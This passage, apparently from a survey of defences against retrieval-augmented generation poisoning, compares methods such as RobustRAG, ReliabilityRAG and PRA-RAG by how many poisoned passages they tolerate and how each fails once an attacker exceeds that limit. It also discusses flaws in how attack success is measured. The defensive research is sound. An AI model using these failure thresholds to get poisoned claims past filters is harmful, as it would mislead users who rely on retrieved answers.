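| Method | Unit limited | Bad units tolerated | Main assumptions | Model calls | Output | If the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Passage | Fewer than half at best | Honest answers have a large enough lead | One per group, plus one for keywords | Best for short answers | The attacker may choose the answer |
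| ReliabilityRAG | Passage | Fewer than half with a perfect test, up to a fifth with an imperfect one | Malicious answers contradict honest ones, and test errors are rare and independent | K + 1, plus tests of each pair | Any text | The filter may remove the honest passages |
| PRA-RAG | Passage | One of eight, in groups of three | Most groups are clean and clearly separate from poisoned ones | One, plus embeddings | Any text | The central group may be poisoned |
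| Unanimous sources | Authenticated party | Up to N − 1, with abstention | Honest sources are read correctly, and identities can't be forged | One per source | Structured action | Wrong action if every source is corrupted |
| Sources with k dissenters allowed | Authenticated party | k, if N > 2k | As above | One per source | Structured action | Abstention at first, wrong action once N − k sources agree on it |
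| Targeted Partition Aggregation | Training example | Up to about half the number of models | The context is clean | One per model for each token | Text or tool choice | The attacker may produce the chosen output |

If an attacker exceeds the limit, a filter can be worse than no defence. When six of ten passages come from an attacker and agree with each other, ReliabilityRAG may remove the four honest ones and leave the model with only the false claim. Ordinary RAG would at least show the model the disagreement. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) more cautiously uses a contradiction only as a reason to escalate the question to human reviewers, never to decide which side is right. This protects the answer better but lets an attacker easily create work for the reviewers.

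Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because many count any answer that contains the false claim, even if the answer rejects it. A defence that warns the user about a false claim can therefore score worse than one that leaves it out. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined TrustRAG, a defence that looks for suspicious clusters of passages and consults the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, searching for the attacker's answer suggested that TrustRAG had prevented 20 successful attacks and caused 20 new ones. When the researchers read the answers, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 cases, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.
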